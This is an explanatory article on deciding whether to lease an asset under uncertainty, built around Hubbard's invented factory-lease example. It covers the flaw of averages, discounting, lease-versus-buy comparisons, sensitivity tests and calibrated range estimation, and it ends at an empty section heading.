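# Deciding whether to lease an asset when its costs and savings are uncertain

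## The lease decision and what a single estimate leaves out

A lease gives a business the use of an asset, such as a machine or a building, for a set period in return for fixed payments. The business knows the payments when it signs, but it can only estimate the benefits, because they depend on how much it will use the asset and how well the asset will work. Decision analysis is a formal way to make such choices. An analyst lists the options, assigns probabilities to whatever is uncertain, and works out which option is best for the decision maker. The management consultant Douglas Hubbard brought a version of this method to a wide business readership in *How to Measure Anything* (first published in 2007), and he explains much of it with one small invented case.

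In that case, a factory can lease a new machine for one step of its manufacturing process. The one-year lease costs $400,000 and cannot be cancelled early. The managers hope the machine will reduce spending on maintenance, labour and raw materials. For each uncertain input, their estimators give a 90% range, which they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Input | 90% range | Midpoint |
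|---|---|---|
| Maintenance savings | $10 to $20 a unit | $15 |
| Labour savings | −$2 to $8 a unit | $3 |
| Raw materials savings | $3 to $9 a unit | $6 |
| Output | 15,000 to 35,000 units a year | 25,000 |

The lower bound on labour savings is negative because the machine may need more work than it saves. The year's savings are the sum of the three savings per unit, multiplied by output. Most business cases would use a single number for each input, and the natural choice is the midpoint of its range, which gives (15 + 3 + 6) × 25,000 = $600,000. Subtracting the lease payment leaves a net saving of $200,000, so on that figure the factory would sign the lease.

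A much less risky lease would produce the same estimate. Suppose a second factory can predict its savings and output almost exactly, with total savings of $23 to $25 a unit and output of 24,000 to 26,000 units. Its midpoints also give $600,000, and even with both inputs at their lower bounds it saves $552,000, well above the cost of the lease. The first factory could make 15,000 units, save the estimated $24 on each, and still lose $40,000 that year. If it saved only $18 a unit as well, it would lose $130,000. The single estimate doesn't show how likely the first factory is to lose money (the chance is about 14%) or how much it could lose.

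A common fix is to add a worst case and a best case. With every input at its lower bound, the factory saves $165,000 and has a net loss of $235,000 after paying for the lease. With every input at its upper bound, it has a net gain of $895,000. These figures show that the outcome is uncertain, but they don't include probabilities, and they are more extreme than they look. If the estimators split the 10% chance of falling outside each range evenly, each input has a 5% chance of falling below its lower bound. For four unrelated inputs, the chance that all of them fall below their lower bounds is about one in 160,000. Hubbard compares using these cases to expecting a bucket of dice to come up all ones or all sixes.

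### Uncertainty, risk and probability

Hubbard defines uncertainty as the existence of more than one possibility. Quantifying it means assigning a probability to each, such as a 60% chance that a market more than doubles in five years, a 30% chance that it grows more slowly, and a 10% chance that it shrinks. Risk is uncertainty in which some possibilities involve a loss. A statement of risk must give both the probability and the size of that loss, such as a 40% chance that an oil well is dry and $12 million of drilling costs is lost. The factory's $200,000 figure gives neither, so it is not a statement of risk by this definition.

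The economist Frank Knight, writing in 1921, used these words differently, keeping "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. Someone following Knight could object that the factory's position is uncertain and that no probability applies to it, because the machine is new to this factory and the year will happen only once, so there is no frequency to base a probability on.

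The answer depends on what a probability is. For a frequentist, it is an idealised frequency in some objective system, like the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. Hubbard (2014), in *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’*, written with Douglas Samuelson, takes the other main position, the Bayesian one, in which a probability describes an observer's uncertainty. Two engineers with different experience can then give different probabilities for the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake. Some estimates are still better than others, and we can test this using a frequency from the estimator's record rather than from the machine. If an estimator gives many 90% ranges and about 90% of them contain the true value, the estimator is calibrated.

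Statisticians argued for years over whether to use probabilities based on judgement. Howard Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, a memoir of the field's early days, recalls that his colleagues at Columbia University in the 1950s objected to them so violently that he kept quiet about his own sympathy for the idea. The practical worry was that careful calculation cannot make up for inputs that are guesses. Raiffa reports the statistician Jimmy Savage's reply: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." That seems right for the lease, because the factory has to sign or decline anyway, and refusing to state a range for output does not make output any more certain. The $600,000 estimate already relies on judgement about all four inputs, but it uses only one value for each.

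A distribution describes which values a quantity might take and how probable they are. A 90% range fixes only part of the distribution, so the analyst has to choose a shape for the rest. The usual first choice is the normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve in which values near the middle are more likely and values farther out become steadily less likely but never impossible. An output of 12,000 units would surprise these estimators, but they have not ruled it out.

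The expected value is an average in which each possible value is weighted by its probability. *The Value of Information in War*, an article on ProbabilityManagement.org, gives the example of a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. The expected loss without an umbrella is $50, so a $25 umbrella is worth buying even for a single day. But without the umbrella, the suit's owner loses either $500 or nothing, and the expected value alone does not show the difference between that risk and a certain bill for $50.

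Hubbard also uses "measurement" more loosely than people do in everyday speech. He means an observation that reduces uncertainty, without necessarily removing it, and whose result can be expressed in numbers. A week's trial of the machine would count, even if it only narrowed the range for labour savings by a dollar or two. A reader commenting on *How to Measure Anything*, a review of Hubbard's book on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a measurement reduces uncertainty on average, but a particular result can increase it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a coin landed heads, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports tails. The odds are now even. If the witness had reported heads, which was much more likely, confidence would have risen to nearly 99%.

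### When midpoints give the right average

The $600,000 is correct as an average, at least under the simplest assumptions.

If each distribution is symmetrical, its midpoint is its expected value. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the inputs move together, so $24 is the correct expected savings per unit. But the same rule for products can be relied on only when the inputs are independent, meaning that knowing one would not change anyone's estimate of the other. If output and savings per unit are independent, $24 × 25,000 gives the correct expected total savings.

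If savings per unit and output are not independent, average total savings can differ from the estimate based on their midpoints. Suppose savings are equally likely to be $20 or $28 a unit, and output is equally likely to be 20,000 or 30,000 units. The midpoints are $24 and 25,000 units, which give an estimate of $600,000. This equals the average if the two are independent. If high savings per unit always come with high output, the average rises to $620,000, and if they always come with low output, it falls to $580,000, though the midpoints are the same.

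The uncertainty can also be asymmetric. Costs often have more room to overrun than to come in low, which pulls the average above the value that has even odds of being exceeded. The US Government Accountability Office's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* states that the average will usually lie above this value, and recommends that estimators state the probability that goes with their single figure. In its example, a programme needs $83,000 of contingency to reach a budget of $908,000, which it still has an even chance of overrunning.

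The larger errors come from nonlinear formulas. In a lecture at MIT, Richard de Neufville gives the example of a system whose performance is x² + 2, where x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. At the average x of 2, performance is 6, but the three possible performances are 3, 6 and 11, which average 6⅔. He exempts linear formulas such as x + 2, but argues that real systems are almost never linear and that a calculation from averages therefore gives the wrong answer. That is slightly too strong for the lease. Savings per unit times output is not linear in the two inputs together, but the midpoints still give the right average if the inputs are independent. The warning does apply once the contract includes a threshold.

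Suppose the owner of the machine charges a penalty of $10 for every unit above 30,000 in the year. The penalty is zero at the midpoint output of 25,000, so a plan built on midpoints leaves it out. But if output is equally likely to be 15,000, 25,000 or 35,000, the penalty is zero in the first two cases and $50,000 in the third, for an average of about $16,700. The average is above zero because low output earns no refund to offset the charge on high output. With a normal distribution fitted to the factory's actual range, the average penalty is about $7,000, and the chance of paying one is roughly 21%.

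A limit on capacity does more damage. If the machine could process only 25,000 units a year, the same three levels of demand would produce 15,000, 25,000 and 25,000 units. At $24 a unit, average savings would drop from $600,000 to $520,000 and the net saving from $200,000 to $120,000, but the midpoint calculation would not change. This pattern is behind the claim in *Flaw of Averages Trilogy*, a set of models from ProbabilityManagement.org, that average profit is less than the profit at average demand. Sam Savage coined the phrase "flaw of averages" in 2000 for the errors people make when they replace uncertain quantities with single numbers, usually averages. The same problem affects schedules, since a project ends only when its last task does. If two tasks run in parallel and each is independently equally likely to take four or six weeks, each takes five weeks on average, but finishing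 both takes an average of five and a half.

The bend can also help the factory. If it could return the machine after six months, it would cut short its bad years and keep its good ones, so its average net saving would be higher than the midpoints suggest. The lease doesn't allow early return, which is one reason the example's arithmetic is so simple. It also means that the main fault of the $200,000 estimate is that it doesn't show how widely the net saving could vary, which better averaging would not fix.

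### Where the method came from

The idea of using judged probabilities in business decisions took shape at Harvard Business School in the late 1950s. Robert Schlaifer, a classical Greek scholar by training, had never taken a statistics course when the school asked him to teach the subject. As Raiffa tells it, Schlaifer read the standard authors, decided they were wrong, and began teaching his own version, which used managers' probability judgements. Raiffa arrived in 1957 and became his mathematics tutor, and in 1961 the two published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Raiffa taught the book's central problem as a tree with four moves: choose what evidence to gather, see the result, choose an action, and learn the true state of affairs. The choice of evidence is therefore part of the decision. Within a few years both men found this scheme too narrow, because a typical business problem,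 like the lease, had several uncertainties at once, and for some of them no sample was available, only the judgement of a production manager or a marketing specialist.

David Hertz, a consultant at McKinsey, published an article on risk in capital investment in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1964. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, credits him in a biography with introducing random simulation to the field, and Baker and Plant (2011), in *David Bendel Hertz*, say that the article defined modern risk analysis. At Stanford, Ronald Howard published a paper in 1966 on the value of information, meaning what it is worth to learn something before choosing. Howard and Raiffa came up with the name "decision analysis" independently. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, complain that people confused the discipline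 with its decision trees, when most of the effort in a real analysis goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results.

As a consultant, Hubbard kept meeting clients who thought their most important quantities could not be measured. In 1994 he began to assemble a procedure for investments in information technology, which he named Applied Information Economics and later used in other areas, including military logistics and environmental policy. He says that each component was familiar in some field but that nobody routinely put them together. That claim is hard to reconcile with the work of the Stanford group, whose consultants had, by their own count, hundreds of person-years of practice by 1984. His useful contribution seems instead to have been turning the method into steps that a manager with a spreadsheet could follow.

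There are five of them, given here with the lease filled in.

1. **Define the decision and the uncertain quantities that bear on it.** The factory must sign or decline, and four inputs determine whether signing pays.
2. **Determine what you know now.** The estimators state ranges and probabilities, and the chance and size of a loss follow from these.
3. **Compute the value of additional information.** If no measurement is worth its cost, go straight to step 5.
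4. **Measure where the value is high.** Then return to step 3 with the new ranges, since a measurement that was worth making before may not be worth making again.
5. **Make the decision and act on it.** The factory weighs the remaining risk against the return. The result brings new decisions, such as whether to lease for a second year.

People who want to measure something tend to start at step 4. In the late 1980s Hubbard advised a small regional bank whose branches sent in more than 60 reports every week. Regulators didn't require most of them. He asked the managers which decisions the reports supported. They could name only a few cases in which an optional report had changed a decision or ever could, and hardly anyone read the other optional reports.

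## Setting out the costs, savings and break-even points

Before any probabilities come in, the factory needs a formula that turns its inputs into a net saving. Suppose each unit costs c₀ to make with the old process and c₁ with the leased machine, and the factory makes Q units in the year. Keeping the old process costs c₀ × Q. Leasing costs L + c₁ × Q, where L is the lease payment. The difference is

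net saving = (c₀ − c₁) × Q − L

So the factory doesn't need to know the total cost of either process. The saving is $24 whether the cost of a unit would fall from $90 to $66 or from $40 to $16. Hubbard splits this difference into savings on maintenance, labour and raw materials, which is convenient because different people in a factory are likely to know about each.

The formula assumes that output would be the same under both options, which may not be true if one machine is faster. Booth, Dinehart and Benson (2015), in *Business Case Analysis for Replacing the Mazak 30Y Mill-Turn Machine in SM-39*, studied a 1986 machine tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that took eight weeks to make one part for weapons experiments. At $300,000 a year and six parts a year, each part cost $50,000. A new machine would take two weeks per part and could make 23 a year, at about $13,000 each. They multiplied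 the difference, about $37,000, by the number of parts the laboratory might make in a year.

At six parts a year, that saving is real only if the staff have something useful to do in the 36 weeks the new machine frees up. At 23 parts a year, the old machine could not have made 17 of them. Crediting the new machine with a $37,000 saving on each of those 17 assumes that the laboratory would otherwise have obtained them for $50,000 apiece. Likewise, the lease's labour savings of $3 a unit reduce spending only if the factory pays for fewer hours or has other work for the people.

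### Which costs to include

A cost belongs in the comparison if it depends on the choice. The $400,000 payment may not be the whole cost of leasing. If delivery and training cost $25,000 and the owner charges $15,000 to take the machine back, the fixed cost rises to $440,000 and the midpoint estimate of the net saving drops from $200,000 to $160,000. At a saving of $24 a unit, the factory then has to make 18,333 units to break even instead of 16,667. A usage limit adds a charge that varies with output, like the penalty above 30,000 units considered earlier.

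Money the factory has already spent doesn't count. *Managing Risk and Uncertainty in Machine Replacement Decisions* (Momani, Khrais and Almahmood, 2024) leaves out the original price of the existing machine for this reason, but includes profit lost because of the investment. If signing the lease lets the factory sell its old machine, the current sale price counts in favour of signing, though with a one-year lease the factory may prefer to store the machine instead.

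Costs that are equal under both options, such as the rent on the building, can be left out of the comparison, after checking that they really are equal. In *Lease VS Purchase Analysis of Alternative Fuel Vehicles*, a student thesis on whether the US Marine Corps should lease or buy its light vehicles, Lebo and Scott (2009) leave out maintenance, assuming that the Corps would spend as much maintaining its own vehicles as it pays for maintenance through the lease. But the government agency that leases out the vehicles bought more than 143,000 of them in 2008, and at that scale it might well maintain them more cheaply. If it does, leaving maintenance out makes buying look better than it is.

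Including amounts that are the same for every option can also make the options harder to compare. Momani and colleagues compare dozens of ways to deal with an ageing machine at a garment factory in Jordan over ten years. Their totals include revenue from the factory's products, so almost every option that keeps the factory producing comes out between $13 million and $14 million. They pick renting and then buying a smaller, more advanced machine, which averages $13.95 million. Buying an advanced machine of the present size straight away averages $13.86 million. The $95,000 gap looks like noise next to the standard deviation of each total, which is about $200,000. Standard deviation measures spread, and in a bell curve about 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the average.

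That impression is probably wrong, or at least too strong. Demand is the largest source of the spread, and weak demand would hurt both options in much the same way. The company needs the spread of the difference between them, which is likely to be considerably smaller and which the paper doesn't report. The paper is more useful as an argument for comparing many options. Refurbishing the existing machine at once averages $13.96 million, slightly more than the option that Momani and colleagues chose, and a simple lease-or-buy comparison would have left it out.

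### Leases that run for several years

Over several years the factory has to add up amounts that arrive at different times. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because the factory could invest today's dollar or use it to borrow less. At a discount rate of 5%, $105 in a year's time is worth $100 today. For a lease of T years,

present value of net saving = Σ (sₜ × Qₜ − Lₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ − set-up costs

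where s is the saving per unit, r is the discount rate, and the sum runs from year 1 to year T. Return charges go into the last year. (A poor first year also makes a poor second year more likely, which matters once probabilities come in.)

Analysts use quite different discount rates. Zeller, Stanko and Tressler (2015), in *How Risky are Your Lease vs. Buy Decisions?*, argue that a lease replaces a loan, so the business should use the rate at which a bank would lend to it, 5% in their example. Momani and colleagues use 10%. Lebo and Scott use 2.3%, an official US government rate with inflation taken out. The Office of Management and Budget updates the government rates each year, and OMB (2026) restricts the current ones to lease-or-purchase and cost-effectiveness studies. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, replaced the government's 2023 guidelines on benefit-cost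 analysis with the 1992 version but kept the leasing rates then in force.

The discount rate should exclude inflation if amounts are in constant purchasing power, and include it if they are in the dollars people will actually pay. It is easy to use the wrong rate for the amounts by mistake.

No positive discount rate could turn the lease into a loss, because it has a net saving every year. A net saving of $200,000 a year for five years has a present value of $935,000 at 2.3%, $866,000 at 5% and $758,000 at 10%. The rate can change the decision when costs come early and returns come late. For example, *Techniques for Treating Uncertainty and Risk* (Marshall, 1988), a US government guide to building investments, plots two projects against the discount rate. Project A is better below 7%, project B is better above it, and A stops being worthwhile at 10%.

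Some analysts raise the discount rate to allow for risk. Zeller and Stanko object in *Risk Manage Capital Investment Decisions* that a single rate then has to cover every cash flow, however uncertain each one is. The problem is worse when comparing costs, because a higher rate lowers the present value of future costs. Adding a premium for risk therefore makes an unpredictable repair bill count for less than a predictable one of the same average size.

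### Leasing or buying

If the factory could also buy the machine, the cost of owning it for T years would be

P + Σ uₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ − R ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ

where P is the price, u is any yearly upkeep that the lease would have covered, and R is the resale value at the end. The savings per unit are the same whoever owns the machine, so they drop out. It follows that a lease-or-buy study cannot tell the factory whether it should have the machine at all. For that it still has to compare the cheaper of the two with the old process.

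Whether leasing or buying is cheaper can depend on how long the factory needs the machine. Suppose the machine's price is $1.3 million, upkeep is $40,000 a year if the factory buys it, the lease costs $400,000 a year, and the discount rate is 5%, with all yearly payments made at the end of the year. If the factory needs the machine for one year, buying is cheaper only if it can resell the machine for more than $1,005,000, or 77% of the price. If it needs the machine for three years, the resale value has to exceed about $370,000. If it needs the machine for five years, buying is cheaper even if the machine ends up worthless. A company may also need an asset for less time than the asset would last. Zeller and colleagues describe a food supplier that might lease trucks for five years, though they would last seven, because old trucks would put off its restaurant customers.

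Lebo and Scott do this kind of calculation with real prices. For 2004 to 2009, they find that buying would have cost the Marine Corps about $1.4 million less than leasing for compact sedans and $0.2 million less for pickup trucks, but $0.8 million more for minivans. Their base case assumes that vehicles lose 25% of their value a year. Buying and leasing would cost the same if sedans lost 36% a year, pickups 28% and minivans 18%. They put the usual loss at 20–25% in the first year and 18–20% a year after that, so sedans could lose value much faster than usual and still be worth buying, while minivans would have to hold their value unusually well. The break-even rate for pickups is only three percentage points above the base case, and that result calls for some caution because Lebo and Scott could not explain past resale prices by a vehicle's model, age or mileage.

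The study by Zeller and colleagues gives a range for most of its inputs. A medical practice needs a microscope for three years. It can buy one for $100,000, give or take $9,000, and resell it for $29,000 to $41,000. It can take a non-cancellable three-year lease at $58,000 a year and guarantee the owner that the microscope will be worth $40,000 at the end. Or it can pay $70,000 a year for a lease that it can end with 30 days' notice. Calibration and maintenance cost an owner $14,000 to $26,000 a year, but the three-year lease sets them at $15,000 by contract. Installation, training and the tax rate are also uncertain.

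| Option | Most likely cost (present value) | Range with a 68% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | $127,000 | $122,000 to $132,000 |
| Fixed three-year lease | $130,000 | $126,000 to $134,000 |
| Lease with 30 days' notice | $142,000 | $140,000 to $144,000 |

Zeller and colleagues conclude that the practice can expect buying to save it $2,000 to $4,000 compared with the fixed lease, provided that costs under the two options run high or low together. If the two costs were independent, the fixed lease would be cheaper about one time in three. The third option is the most expensive over three years, but the table assumes that the practice keeps the microscope for all three. The extra $15,000 over buying pays for the right to return it early, and whether that is worth the money depends on how likely the practice is to want to return it.

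### What the ranges settle on their own

Sometimes ranges are enough. If the lease pays even with every input at its worst bound, the factory can sign without estimating any probabilities, and if it loses money with every input at its best, the factory can decline. The second factory described earlier, with its narrow ranges, was in the first position. So was Los Alamos, at least as far as output was concerned: over 17 years, Booth and colleagues put the present value of the new machine at $2.9 million with six parts a year and $11.4 million with 23. The laboratory didn't need a better forecast of how many parts it would make. (It might still have wanted to check the $37,000.)

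Hubbard's factory has no such luck, because the $400,000 payment falls between its worst-case savings of $165,000 and its best-case savings of $1,295,000.

Some decision rules don't need probabilities. Under maximin, the factory chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Signing could lose $235,000 and declining loses nothing, so it would decline the lease. Under minimax regret, it chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the better one. If the factory signs and everything goes badly, it is $235,000 worse off than if it had declined. If it declines and everything would have gone well, it misses out on $895,000. Signing has the smaller maximum regret, so under this rule the factory would sign.

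The two rules disagree, and each gives strange advice if the price of the lease changes. Under maximin, the factory would turn down any lease costing more than $165,000, even though the machine saves $600,000 on average. Under minimax regret, it would accept any price up to $730,000, including $700,000, at which it would lose $100,000 on average. This happens because savings per unit are multiplied by output, which puts the best case much farther above $600,000 than the worst case is below it. Both rules use only the ends of the ranges, so a single estimator who stretches an upper bound can change the answer. More careful versions of maximin apply it to a set of probability distributions instead of only to the extremes.

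A milder habit is to estimate every benefit on the low side and every cost on the high side. Marshall thinks this suits someone who would be badly hurt by a poor project but would lose nothing by rejecting a good one, and points out that a construction firm that bid this way would win few contracts. Suppose each of the factory's estimators lowers a midpoint slightly, to $12 for maintenance, $1 for labour, $5 for materials and 21,000 units of output. Together, these small changes reduce the savings to $378,000 and turn an estimated gain of $200,000 into a loss of $22,000. A reader of the result could not tell how much of the change came from caution and how much from evidence.

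The extremes are also very unlikely, as the one-in-160,000 chance calculated earlier showed, and the same thing happens on a smaller scale with the three savings per unit. Adding up their lower bounds and then their upper bounds gives $11 to $37. Hubbard (2010), the second edition of his book, shows how to find the proper 90% range for the total when the inputs are independent and normally distributed:

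1. Take the distance from each midpoint to its upper bound: $5, $5 and $3.
2. Square these distances and add them up: 25 + 25 + 9 = 59.
3. Take the square root, which is 7.68.
4. Add and subtract it from the total of the midpoints, $24.

The result is $16.32 to $31.68. This is narrower than the range from adding the bounds because a poor result on one saving usually comes with a better one on another. Hubbard says that adding the bounds exaggerates the range slightly, but that seems an understatement, since it gives a range $26 wide instead of about $15. With 36 independent inputs of equal width, adding the bounds would give a range six times too wide.

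Zeller and Stanko try to make the best and worst cases more useful by treating them as nearly impossible extremes, each three standard deviations from the average. In their example the worst case is a loss of $79,000 and the best a gain of $149,000, so the average is $35,000 and the standard deviation is $38,000. The shortcut is reasonable for a quick look at a list of costs, but it is inaccurate for the lease. It puts the average net saving at $330,000, halfway between −$235,000 and +$895,000, when the average is $200,000, and it puts the chance of loss at about 4% instead of 14%. The error comes partly from the inputs, since the factory's bounds are 90% ranges and were not meant as extremes. But the midpoint would still be too high with wider bounds, because savings and output would still be multiplied together.

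### Changing one input at a time

A less severe test varies one input across its range and holds the others at their midpoints. It is used with the break-even point, the value of that input at which the net saving is zero. With savings of $24 a unit, the factory breaks even at 400,000 ÷ 24 = 16,667 units. At 25,000 units, it needs savings of $16 a unit to break even. Labour and materials save $9 a unit at their midpoints, so maintenance must save the other $7.

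| Input | 90% range | Annual savings across the range | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 15,000 to 35,000 units | $360,000 to $840,000 | 16,667 units |
| Maintenance savings | $10 to $20 a unit | $475,000 to $725,000 | $7 |
| Labour savings | −$2 to $8 a unit | $475,000 to $725,000 | −$5 |
| Raw materials savings | $3 to $9 a unit | $525,000 to $675,000 | −$2 |

Only output has a break-even point inside its range. With the other inputs at their midpoints, the lease would still pay even if the machine added $4 a unit to labour costs. Output is therefore the uncertainty to examine first, and the factory needed only division to find this out. Analysts often show such results in a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the widest at the top. Momani and colleagues drew one for the garment factory, and there too demand came first, with maintenance costs second.

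The ranking depends on varying each input across its own range. A spider diagram, another common chart, changes every input by the same percentage, and it would rank labour savings last. A 10% change in output moves the factory's total savings by $60,000, compared with $37,500 for maintenance savings, $15,000 for materials savings and $7,500 for labour savings. But the estimators are so unsure about labour savings that the width of their estimated range is more than three times its midpoint. Across that range, labour savings affect the total as much as maintenance savings do.

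The test doesn't show how likely any of these values is. Marshall gives the example of a time clock that controls a building's heating and air conditioning. The best estimate of its benefits is twice its costs, but if energy prices rise slowly, the benefits are only 0.8 times the costs. The owner learns that the clock could lose money, but not how likely a loss is.

The test also doesn't show what happens when several inputs are poor together. The break-even points in the table hold only while the other inputs stay at their midpoints. If output is 20,000 units, which is well inside its range, the factory needs savings of $20 a unit instead of $16 to break even. The break-even point then rises from $7 to $11 for maintenance and from −$5 to −$1 for labour. Both points are now inside their ranges, so either input could cause a loss, which neither could do when output was at its midpoint.

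Plotting savings per unit against output helps show when the lease makes money. With savings above $26.67 a unit, it makes money at any output in the range, and with savings below $11.43, it loses money at any of those outputs. Between those two figures, the result depends on both savings per unit and output. The midpoint for savings, $24 a unit, is in this middle region.

When all four inputs vary at once, the lease has the 14% chance of loss given earlier. A manager who took the table at face value might put the risk at about 8.5%, which is the chance that output falls below 16,667 units if a normal distribution is fitted to its range. But the three savings can also cause a loss together. With output held at 25,000 units, they have about a 4% chance of totalling less than $16, even though each would have to fall outside its range to cause a loss alone.

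## Getting reliable ranges from people

Both of those percentages, and the 14% for all four inputs together, depend on the estimators' ranges. A range that is too narrow makes the lease look safer than it is. Many people find ranges hard to give. Some refuse, saying nobody can know the figure, and others give a range and then admit it was a guess.

Hubbard (2010) handles both cases by asking what the person does know. One of his trainees put the wingspan of a Boeing 747 at 100 to 120 feet, then said she had no idea whether that was right. Someone with no idea should not give a range only 20 feet wide, so Hubbard asked her about more extreme values. She said the wingspan couldn't be 20 feet and was unlikely to be under 50. She also ruled out 500 feet and, after some thought, set her upper bound at 250. Her real 90% range was therefore 50 to 250 feet. The wingspan is around 200 feet, depending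 on the model, so only her second range contained it.

People's first ranges are often too narrow because of anchoring, the tendency of a number already in mind to pull later estimates towards it. Many people think of a single figure, then add and subtract an allowance for error that is usually too small. Hubbard's procedure instead starts with a wide range and narrows it.

1. **Start with absurd values.** For the cost of a new factory, he would start with $1,000 to $10 billion and remove whatever the estimator knows to be ridiculous. If the equipment alone costs $12 million, the lower bound rises at once.
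2. **Test each bound separately.** With a 5% chance left on each side, the estimator should be 95% sure that the true value is above the lower bound, and 95% sure that it is below the upper one.
3. **Argue against the range.** The estimator assumes that the true value fell outside it and explains how that happened.
4. **Compare the range with an equivalent bet.** The estimator imagines two ways to win $1,000. One pays if the true value is inside the range, and the other pays on a spin of a dial with a 90% chance of winning. Someone who prefers the spin should widen the range, and someone who prefers to bet on the range should narrow it. The range is right when the estimator doesn't mind which bet to take.

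About 80% of people prefer the spin when they first try the bet. The bet doesn't need to involve real money, because pretending to bet improves people's estimates almost as much as actually betting does.

The third step has changed. In 2010 Hubbard asked for two reasons why an estimate might be right and two why it might be wrong. In *Measuring everything that matters* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that the reasons in favour don't help much, because people already favour their own answer. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had studied the same tendency in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), asking whether people become overconfident by noticing the evidence for their chosen answer and disregarding the evidence against it.

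### Estimating the factory's output

Suppose an analyst asks the production manager how many units the factory will make next year. She replies that she can't know because most of the orders haven't come in. The plan is for 25,000 units, she adds, but that is a guess. The analyst sets the plan aside because it would strongly anchor her estimates, and asks whether the factory could make only 1,000 units. She says no, because customers have already ordered 9,000. The analyst then asks whether it could make 100,000. She says no again, because the line can produce only about 45,000 if it runs day and night. The manager has now given a range of 9,000 to 45,000, although she said she couldn't know the number.

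For the lower bound, the analyst asks her whether she is 95% sure that output will be above 9,000. She is much surer than that, and she is still comfortable at 12,000 and 15,000. At 18,000 she hesitates and says that is about right. For the upper bound, she considers 40,000, but that would need a night shift from January, which she hasn't hired, so she settles on 32,000.

Next, the analyst asks her to imagine that the year is over and output fell outside 18,000 to 32,000, and to explain why. Perhaps the largest customer, which takes a third of the output, left in the spring of an already slow year, or a competitor closed and its customers came to the factory. She had not considered either possibility, so she widens the range to between 16,000 and 34,000.

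The analyst then offers her a choice between the spin and a bet that pays $1,000 if output is between 16,000 and 34,000. She prefers the spin. When the analyst widens the range to 15,000 to 35,000, she no longer has a preference, so this is her 90% range.

If that range is right and a normal distribution describes her uncertainty, 18,000 to 32,000 units had only a 75% chance of containing the year's output. If she had taken the plan and allowed 3,000 units either way, the chance would have been 38%.

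The bet tests the whole range, so it would not reveal a lopsided one, with a 9% chance of a value below it and a 1% chance of a value above it. Low output is the danger for the lease, so it is worth an extra minute to have the manager also compare a bet that output will exceed her lower bound with a spin that has a 95% chance of winning. The analyst should ask about output before telling the manager that the lease breaks even at 16,667 units, because a manager who wants the new machine could easily talk herself into a lower bound of 17,000.

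The quantity needs a clear definition. Hubbard asked a security expert at the US Department of Veterans Affairs how long computer viruses put its systems out of action. The expert said that nobody could know, because some outages were short and others long. But Hubbard wanted the average, which varies much less than single outages do. The expert soon ruled out an average of more than 10 hours or less than 6, and then, remembering his training, widened the range to between 4 and 12 hours. Hubbard suspects that some experts resist giving a range because they fear being held to it. It may help to tell the production manager that her lower bound is not a sales target.

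Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones even when they have no reason to think the known odds are better, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961. They might therefore prefer the spin without believing it is more likely to pay, which Hubbard says is the only possible reason to prefer it. Someone with this preference would keep widening a range that was already wide enough. Most people start with ranges that are much too narrow, so the error is probably tolerable and may even help.

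The same bet works for a single event, such as the largest customer leaving. *How the equivalent bet test actually works*, a forum post from 2021, compares winning €10,000 if a statement is true with winning it for rolling less than four on a die, which has a 50% chance. Changing the chance of winning the second bet until the two seem equally good gives the person's probability that the statement is true.

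### Scoring an estimator

About 70% of the judgements that a calibrated person makes with 70% confidence should prove true, and the same applies at every other level of confidence. Trainers can score 90% ranges simply by counting how many contain the true value. They use general-knowledge questions, such as when Shakespeare was born, because they can check the answers immediately, whereas the factory would have to wait a year to check one range for output.

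A calibrated estimator can still have bad luck. If the questions are independent, the chance that exactly k out of n ranges contain the truth is

C(n, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. The table uses this formula for a calibrated estimator, and the same formula with 0.75 and 0.25 for an overconfident one, whose supposed 90% ranges contain the truth only 75% of the time.

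| Ranges that contain the truth | Chance for a calibrated estimator | Chance for the overconfident estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer out of 10 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 7 or fewer out of 10 | 7% | 47% |
| 14 or fewer out of 20 | 1% | 38% |
| 16 or fewer out of 20 | 13% | 77% |

A calibrated person has a 1 in 612 chance of getting five or fewer out of ten, yet 56% of the people who take Hubbard's tests do that badly, which luck can't explain. Short tests are much worse at detecting milder overconfidence. The overconfident estimator in the table has a 53% chance of getting at least eight out of ten and a 23% chance of at least 17 out of 20. A perfect score doesn't prove much either, because a calibrated estimator will get 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time.

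For true-or-false questions, the estimator gives an answer and a probability between 50% and 100% that it is correct. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of correct answers. In Hubbard's example, the probabilities for ten answers add up to 7.9. He considers someone probably overconfident if they get at least 2.5 fewer right than expected, which here means five or fewer. On average, his trainees expect to get 74% right but get 62%.

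Comparing the total number of correct answers with the number expected can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time both when they are 60% sure and when they are 100% sure. If they use each level equally often, the totals will match exactly, even though they are underconfident at the first level and overconfident at the second. With enough answers, it is better to check each level separately.

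Counting how many ranges contain the true value has a similar weakness. An estimator could score nine out of ten by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one, which would be useless to the factory. So the width of the ranges also matters, and it depends on how much the estimator knows about the subject. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) examined calibration separately from discrimination, which is roughly the ability to tell likely answers from unlikely ones. They found that feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence, but such feedback would not teach a production manager anything about next year's orders.

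### What training achieves

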